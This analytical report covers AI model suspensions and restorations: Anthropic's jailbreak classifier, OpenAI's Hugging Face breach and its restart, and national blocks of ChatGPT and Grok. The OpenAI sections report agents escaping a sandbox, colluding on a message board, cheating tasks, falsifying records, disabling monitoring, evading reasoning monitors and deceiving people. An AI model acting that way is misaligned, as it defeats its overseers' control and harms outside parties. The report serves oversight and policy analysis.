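Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain information but not enough detail to help an attacker. It does not describe how the testers varied the technique, which affects how much this result proves. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

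The change also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5 already had a much larger one than earlier Anthropic models. On launch day, security workers had joked online that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase in wrongly blocked requests, so users can't judge whether the new classifier's benefit justifies it.

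In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It classed requests to find vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, and said it expected to allow many of them. Anthropic therefore got Fable 5 back by blocking something it considered low-risk. That may still have been sensible, since most customers would prefer an overcautious model to none.

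### What CAISI tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before Claude Fable 5 returned. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is independent of Anthropic, so its testing provided an outside check that OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o lacked.

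But Anthropic paraphrased this verdict and gave no test results or description of the method. Earlier in June, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety. The verdict also covers the original safeguards. If those were already extraordinarily strong, CAISI's tests do not explain why the model had to be suspended or what had to improve before it could return.

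Better public evidence came four weeks after Fable 5's return, when the non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The report estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was well protected by the industry's standards, but it can't show how much the new classifier contributed, because there was no matching test of the June version.

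### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion here means the models reaching foreign military intelligence services. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, help write standards for later ones, and tell the government about malicious use.

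Anthropic published more detailed commitments of its own:

- Government testers will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They will also be able to test the safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- The company will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
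- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic says some of these commitments continue nearly two years of earlier cooperation. They mostly concern future models and the company's conduct, so they would help a government that had lost confidence in Anthropic, but they provide almost no evidence about whether Fable 5 was safe on 1 July. They would also be hard to enforce, because Anthropic set no deadline for notifying the government and named no event that would take a model back out of service.

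Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide in one step, except on other companies' cloud platforms, where it returned later. A trial with a small share of users would have added little protection against a determined attacker, but it could have shown how often the new classifier blocked legitimate work. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence but said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access, so officials kept some informal influence over who could use Mythos 5.

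### A proposed scale for jailbreak severity

Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides had no common way to measure. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. Assessors would score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
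| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

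The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the scores understate the danger, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have scored high, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero now, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

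If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be at or near CJS-0. The rule is reasonable, since an attacker gains little from working hard to get something freely available. But Anthropic, whose model was in dispute, helped write it. And if assessors count what a jailbroken rival can do, one poorly protected model would make jailbreaks of every other model look less serious, although the public would be no safer.

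CNAS proposed a different four-part test, covering how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how widely available the method is, and the jailbreak's "depth". Depth means whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long agent tasks. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, which is a significant gap because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours could carry out much of an attack by itself.

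The two proposals also differ on who does the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. Anthropic's draft does not assign the job to anyone. This matters because developers and researchers often disagree about severity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies contest the severity of what researchers report and decide alone when to update their safeguards. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has direct experience of the problem.

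In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software vulnerabilities. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft, though the forum may not have based its system directly on it.

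Anthropic has said that for jailbreaks rated most severe on its own scale, it would start deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It has not set a level on that scale at which a model should be withdrawn, or said what a developer would have to show to bring it back.

### Objections to the order and the deal

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be transparent and based on law and technical facts. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks export limits on AI may sometimes be justified, also called for clear rules and consistent standards. He questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company was already in a long dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

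Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order followed from a risk evaluation, not a phone call. Other departments had not reviewed it because the law did not require them to. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was CAISI's job. His answer suggests that CAISI contributed to the suspension as well as the model's return, but it didn't include what CAISI had found before the order.

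Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the order, dismisses the idea that there was a jailbreak at all in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, but still argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. His position is reasonable, because officials may have to act in an emergency before they can prove their case, and the developer can challenge the evidence afterwards. But this approach requires a known procedure for ending the suspension, and Anthropic had none to follow.

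Anthropic negotiated the model's return over about two and a half weeks. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. His objection applies to the model's return as much as to the order suspending it. Nobody outside the talks knew in advance what Anthropic had to prove, whereas the FAA published what each 737 MAX needed before it could carry passengers and answered public comments on the repair.

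Other developers therefore can't tell whether the classifier, CAISI's tests or the promises of cooperation persuaded Lutnick. Whether a company gets its model back might depend more on how much future access it promises than on how sound its repair is.

Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau can limit their models if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. OpenAI had already felt some of this pressure. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

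## OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach: restarting work under the company's own rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Because the breach didn't come from a public product, OpenAI had to decide when to resume training and testing its most powerful models, rather than when to restore a service.

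OpenAI decided to restart work twice. It first restarted evaluations on 7 July, before it understood what its agents had been doing, and the breach followed within days. The second restart took weeks and came with stricter rules, but OpenAI wrote those rules and judged for itself whether it had met them.

### The restart before the breach

The agents were taking cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

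On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service that supplied the agents with software. The next day, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, staff found signs of an intrusion that had reached administrator level. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July. Agents had internet access again on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

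The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and when work restarted, OpenAI gave similar agents the same kind of task. It had closed the routes the earlier agents used, but had not changed whatever made them look for a route. Closing the routes alone would have been a reasonable response to an outside attacker.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised, and instances of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage did not know the board existed or realise how much the agents' communication mattered.

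A second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. So at least two groups had seen the agents communicating before the evaluations resumed. A search of OpenAI's internal reports in early July, like Biogen's search of its trial records, should have found both warnings.

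OpenAI has not explained why the information failed to reach the right people. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says they "should have". Both say the review of how staff handled the warnings is unfinished. The missing explanation matters because the July restart failed partly through poor internal communication, which better isolation would not fix.

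### What OpenAI stopped after 19 July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the two incidents. It then shut down far more than it had two weeks earlier.

| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
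| The evaluation the agents had been taking | 19–20 July | No date announced |
| The internal model behind most of the breach, and models derived from it | By 25 July | No return announced |
| Training of the latest models meant for release | After the incident, for two weeks | By 18 August, with smaller runs first |
| The largest planned training run | After the incident | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | After the incident | Still on hold on 1 September |

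The training in the table is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI moved the weights of the internal model to restricted storage and removed the other copies. On 23 July, staff reported they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but six days later they found another version still in use. A company needs a complete list of what is running before it can be sure a suspension has taken effect.

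The slowdown had another cause besides the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI might therefore have tightened its safeguards that summer even without the breach.

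GPT-5.6 Sol, another model that took part in the breach, stayed available to customers. OpenAI argued that the public version had protections the test environment lacked. When its researchers later recreated the test situation with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls, the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If that result holds outside the laboratory, it was reasonable to suspend only the unprotected use.

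### Bringing the work back in steps

OpenAI first restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then examined each piece of research separately to decide whether it could resume. Work on Astra and on cybersecurity had to meet the strictest requirements, and much of it was still on hold in mid-August. Safety and alignment research had priority for moving to the new environments. (Alignment is the work of making models behave as their developers intend.)

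The requirements included stronger isolation for any code a model writes and network controls meant to keep working even after an attacker has taken over one part of the system. Like Boeing's limit on the stabiliser, the network controls reduce the damage if the first safeguard fails.

OpenAI also tried to change how its models behave. Its investigation found that agents had cheated on tasks, refused to give up on ones that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted each other's goals. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It is also teaching models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

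These corrective actions match the causes OpenAI identified. But training takes time to show results, while engineers can install and test a network control within days, so the evidence for the second restart was much stronger on containment than on behaviour.

### Why the largest run resumed

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would hold back its largest training run while it used smaller runs to assess the models' behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The largest run was still on hold on 26 August and restarted on 28 August.

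OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains the restart only by saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It does not report what the smaller runs had shown or what result would have kept the large run on hold. In August, OpenAI had set two conditions, better safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour, but it publicly tied the restart only to the first.

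The closest thing to evidence on the second is a test OpenAI modelled on the breach. Researchers took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and gave each model a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

That difference is encouraging because the test recreates the pressure under which earlier agents had misbehaved. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials, which OpenAI does not give. Even if Astra had passed 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. The run that restarted on 28 August was also meant to produce future versions of Astra, and further training could change their behaviour. Within a month, OpenAI had rejected one later version for deceiving people and going beyond its instructions.

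### A thirty-minute rule for stopping

OpenAI's new monitoring system checks what agents do and, where available, their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. Simple detectors run continuously and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding.

The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, on-call staff could let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

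If both steps go as planned, a pause begins about an hour after the system detects a problem. That would have been fast enough to make a difference in July, when the agents took several hours to gather on the new message board and about three days to reach Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI is also building tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

The monitoring covers every use of Astra with tools, and all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company under commercial pressure might be tempted to cut that cost, which is one reason for an outside body to make the monitoring binding.

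The rule is a good trigger for suspending work again, with a deadline and a default. OpenAI has published nothing as exact about ending a pause. In its technical report, it promises to clarify who can approve a restoration, but it doesn't say who that is or what they would need to see. Perez found the same imbalance in AI laws and policies generally.

### Testing the monitor on the old incident

OpenAI tested the new monitoring on records from July. The company concluded that the system would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Its existing monitors had not been running on these evaluations.

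Replaying a past incident is a sensible minimum test, since a repaired monitor should at least detect the known failure. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so a good result was likely. A stronger test would use records of other misbehaviour that the monitor's designers had never seen. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms, and staff who receive too many will learn to dismiss its alerts.

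The test also relies on alerts leading to action. The June alert correctly identified the evaluation, but the evaluation continued, so the thirty-minute rule matters at least as much as the better detector.

Agents may also interfere with the monitor. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Only weeks earlier, it had restarted its largest run with monitoring as one of the main safeguards. The disclosure suggests that the July replay was too easy a test, though it doesn't prove that the restart was wrong.

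### What the outside investigators could do

OpenAI brought in three outside organisations. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company working with OpenAI's outside lawyers, helped check the main findings and suggest changes. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, examined why the agents had behaved as they did.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted around $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

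METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They wrongly believed the scorer would reject the answers they already had. Hiding the answers better would therefore leave their main motive in place. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed, always on a small scale. A monitor that relies on such records could therefore miss something.

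OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the observation in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation process and planned repairs. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed except where the text noted it.

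METR also acknowledged that it wanted AI companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for sharing so much. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, was less impressed and called for a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board.

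The investigation provided good evidence about what the agents did, and OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing it while an inquiry was still unfinished. But it did not amount to outside approval of the restart, because OpenAI's accounts do not describe any of the three organisations as having the power to block one, and METR could not assess the repairs on which it depended. No outsider has publicly examined why work continued despite the warnings in May and June.

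The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

A group of senior safety staff at OpenAI reviewed the repairs and could make recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. It may be independent of the managers who run the research, but it belongs to the same organisation and answers to no regulator.

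### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). By then it had also begun requiring models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them. This corrected an important weakness, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the breach.

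On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision applied only to this model, not to the whole 6.1 generation, since OpenAI has published a safety document for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

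After the GPT-4o rollback in 2025, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch. It kept that promise when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the model as an expected major improvement in working without human help. The cancellation is better evidence of changed conduct than a new policy would be, because OpenAI had to give up that improvement. Outsiders still cannot tell how close the decision was, because OpenAI did not publish the standard that the model failed to meet.

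### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its stricter cybersecurity safeguards could get in the way of some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). OpenAI had also made the model refuse more high-risk requests after finding that it resisted jailbreaks less well than before.

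These changes mainly protect against misuse by people, but OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 because of how the model itself behaved. The results on model behaviour are mixed. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the safety overview from OpenAI's own report on the model in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

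All of these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the version already in public use, so they do not show how much less deceptive GPT-6.2 is than GPT-6.1, the version OpenAI rejected. OpenAI may have decided that a new model must behave roughly as well as the one it replaces, and that GPT-6.2 came close enough while GPT-6.1 did not. That rule would be workable, but leaving out known obstacles also misleads people, and GPT-6.2 did worse on that measure than GPT-6 Astra.

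Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises tests can behave better in them than it would elsewhere. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether he is right. His argument is strongest for tests that staged an opportunity to misbehave, like the one Astra passed before release, because they are useful only if the model treats the opportunity as real.

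Fast development adds to the problem. In September, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* noted that GPT-6.1 already existed and that most of its training could take as little as a week. If a developer can replace a rejected model that fast, checking whether the replacement is better may take longer than building it.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, the day before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately, and misled the public about safety. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The warnings in May and June support that claim, at least for the weeks just before the breach.

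California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end what the state calls a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counted very many violations. A court order could matter much more, because it might let someone outside OpenAI enforce conditions on its research.

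Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The figures are the state's, no court has decided the case, and the gap could partly reflect different definitions of losing control. If the figures are right, anyone judging the August restart from OpenAI's public statements didn't know about roughly two-thirds of these incidents.

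The state served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, during its investigation. A subpoena lets the state choose which records to demand, whereas METR could study only the period and questions OpenAI had agreed to. The alleged difference between 80 and 27 shows why the power to choose records could matter in deciding whether a developer is ready to resume.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.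 This is a fair objection to treating OpenAI as uniquely careless, but it does not address the complaint that OpenAI kept going despite its own warnings.

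## ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Southeast Asia: national blocks lifted on conditions

OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to restart its research in August 2026, but three years earlier it had needed approval from Italy's data protection authority to bring ChatGPT back to the country. The authority had stopped the chatbot on privacy grounds and then published a dated list of required changes. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. All three governments restored access within about three weeks, relying largely on what the company told them.

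### Italy's nine conditions

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at OpenAI, the Italian authority, known as the Garante, barred the company from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. ChatGPT then went offline there. The breach involved users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante also objected that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data and lacked a sufficient legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models.

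OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and the company then asked the regulator in writing to lift the order. In response, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before ChatGPT could return.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 | Due before the return? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it uses personal data for training | 30 April | Yes |
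| Let people in Italy, including non-users, object to that use | 30 April | Yes |
| Let them have false information about themselves corrected or, failing that, erased | 30 April | Yes |
| Show users the privacy notice before they sign up or first log back in | 30 April | Yes |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Yes |
| Give users an easy way to object to training on their own data, if it relied on "legitimate interest" instead of consent | 30 April | Yes |
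| Ask every user's age and turn away those who say they are under age | 30 April | Yes |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media | 15 May | No |
| Submit a plan for verifying users' ages | 31 May | No |
| Start carrying out that plan | 30 September | No |

The block would lapse on the day OpenAI met the first seven conditions, so the company knew exactly what it had to do to get the block lifted. It also had to report what it had done by each deadline, and could be fined for failing to reply. The Garante reserved the right to step in again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI carried out the measures badly.

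ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days early. OpenAI had sent the Garante a note describing its changes, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia*. The changes included an online opt-out form and a fuller privacy policy that people could read before signing up. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe, so the Italian order also helped people outside Italy.

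An official in Rome could check most of the first seven conditions by opening the website and looking for the notice, the forms and the question about age. But the official could not see whether OpenAI had stopped training on the data of someone who had objected. A child could also get past the age question just by giving a false answer.

The Garante seems to have recognised this, since it asked for proper age checks later. Allowing more time for them was reasonable because they were harder to build. But for up to five months after ChatGPT's return, nothing in the conditions would stop a child who lied about their age.

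### The later deadlines and the annulled fine

With ChatGPT back in service, the Garante could enforce the remaining conditions by blocking it again or by fining OpenAI. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and without properly informing users. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues, 2025) adds that the violations included a lack of effective age verification, which had exposed minors to unsuitable content.

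These findings don't show that OpenAI missed the September 2023 deadline, because the investigation had started with ChatGPT as it was in March 2023. But the order for another media campaign suggests that the Garante was dissatisfied with how OpenAI had handled the one due in May 2023.

OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled both the fine and the campaign order on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, one national authority takes the lead on a company that operates across borders, and for OpenAI this had become Ireland's, according to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law, so three years after the block it had not settled whether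 the original complaints were justified.

The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that the block worked anyway, because within weeks OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age verification system. This is largely right about the measures OpenAI needed to return, although at that stage the Garante required only that users declare their age. The argument doesn't apply to the later conditions, because the Garante had already lifted the block.

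Those conditions had deadlines but no fixed penalty for missing them. The Garante could have ruled that the block would resume if OpenAI missed one, for example on 1 October 2023 if age checks had not begun. OpenAI would then have had the same reason to meet the later deadlines as the earlier ones.

### How three governments restored Grok

In late December 2025 xAI added a button to X, the social network owned by the same group, that made it easy to edit images, including other people's photos. Users asked Grok to put women they knew or had seen online into bikinis or sexual poses, and simple requests worked without a jailbreak. The European non-profit AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok's public account on X generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire and 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be under 18 (*AI-generated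 Image Abuse*, 2026).

| Country | Blocked | Restored | Main basis for the return | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | From 1 February | A letter from X Corp. to the minister | Continuous checks and the threat of a new ban |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | A meeting, and X's confirmation that safeguards were in place | Continuous monitoring and a warning of firm action |
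| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | Information from xAI, which officials said they had checked | Monitoring of xAI's "self-policing" and legal commitments |

Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards, but the replies mainly described how users could report images. Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that the block would last "until effective safeguards are implemented". Officials met X's representatives on 21 January and ended the block two days later. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that the regulator relied on the company's explanations and "initial confirmation", and mentions no test. Malaysia had good reason to want more than the company's explanations, because it had rejected X's written answers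 as inadequate two weeks earlier.

The Philippine government moved fastest. Its technology secretary, Henry Aguda, told xAI that if it protected the Philippines, the government would unblock Grok and the company could use the country "as a reference in other countries", according to Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges*. Three days after the block began, his department called the issue resolved without explaining what xAI had fixed. The department had not yet met with the company, according to Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI's fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026).

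It's unclear what xAI promised the Philippines. The country's cybercrime centre said xAI had told it that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation" (Interaksyon, *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes*, 2026). Two days later, the technology department described much narrower commitments to tighten limits on requests involving real people and strengthen enforcement of xAI's usage policy.

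Accounts of the checking also conflict. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) says that several agencies carried out a technical assessment before Grok returned, while Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) places this assessment before the ban. An official from the cybercrime centre said that the government had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied with them. But the department relied on information from xAI to conclude that the company had dealt with the immediate misuse.

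Indonesia kept its block the longest and was the most explicit that Grok's return was provisional. X Corp. wrote to the minister promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and an incident procedure. A senior official, Alexander Sabar, called this "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said his ministry would keep verifying the measures and would ban Grok again if it found violations (ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*). In effect, Indonesia planned to test the measures after Grok returned. Sabar did not say how many violations would lead to a new ban.

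According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, the authorities had said they would lift all three blocks only once the companies had demonstrated compliance and built stronger preventive safeguards. By that standard, all three governments restored Grok too early, because the evidence they described publicly was mostly the company's account of its own work.

### Did the images stop?

Grok's images of people in minimal attire became much rarer on X. AI Forensics found that by 13–14 January they made up less than 10 per cent of the images in its sample from Grok's public account. The blocks may have contributed, but European regulators were also pressing X by then, and the company had restricted the account's image tool to paying subscribers. The share may also have fallen partly because different people were now making the images.

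AI Forensics reported that people were using Grok's own website and app to make far more explicit material than its public account produced. It also reported that on 20 January Grok could still generate sexualised images of individuals.

In the most useful test, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photos of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67 per cent) on 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access (The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*). With so few requests, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

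The reporters did not ask for full nudity, and they did not test from Southeast Asia. X had announced extra restrictions where such images are illegal, without naming the places, so Grok may have been more restricted in Manila than in London. Still, the results should have worried any government that had accepted a general assurance that the problem was solved.

Later evidence is mixed. In June 2026 WIRED found dozens of highly sexualised deepfakes, some photorealistic, on Grok's website. But researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the "undressing" of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

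### What one country can check

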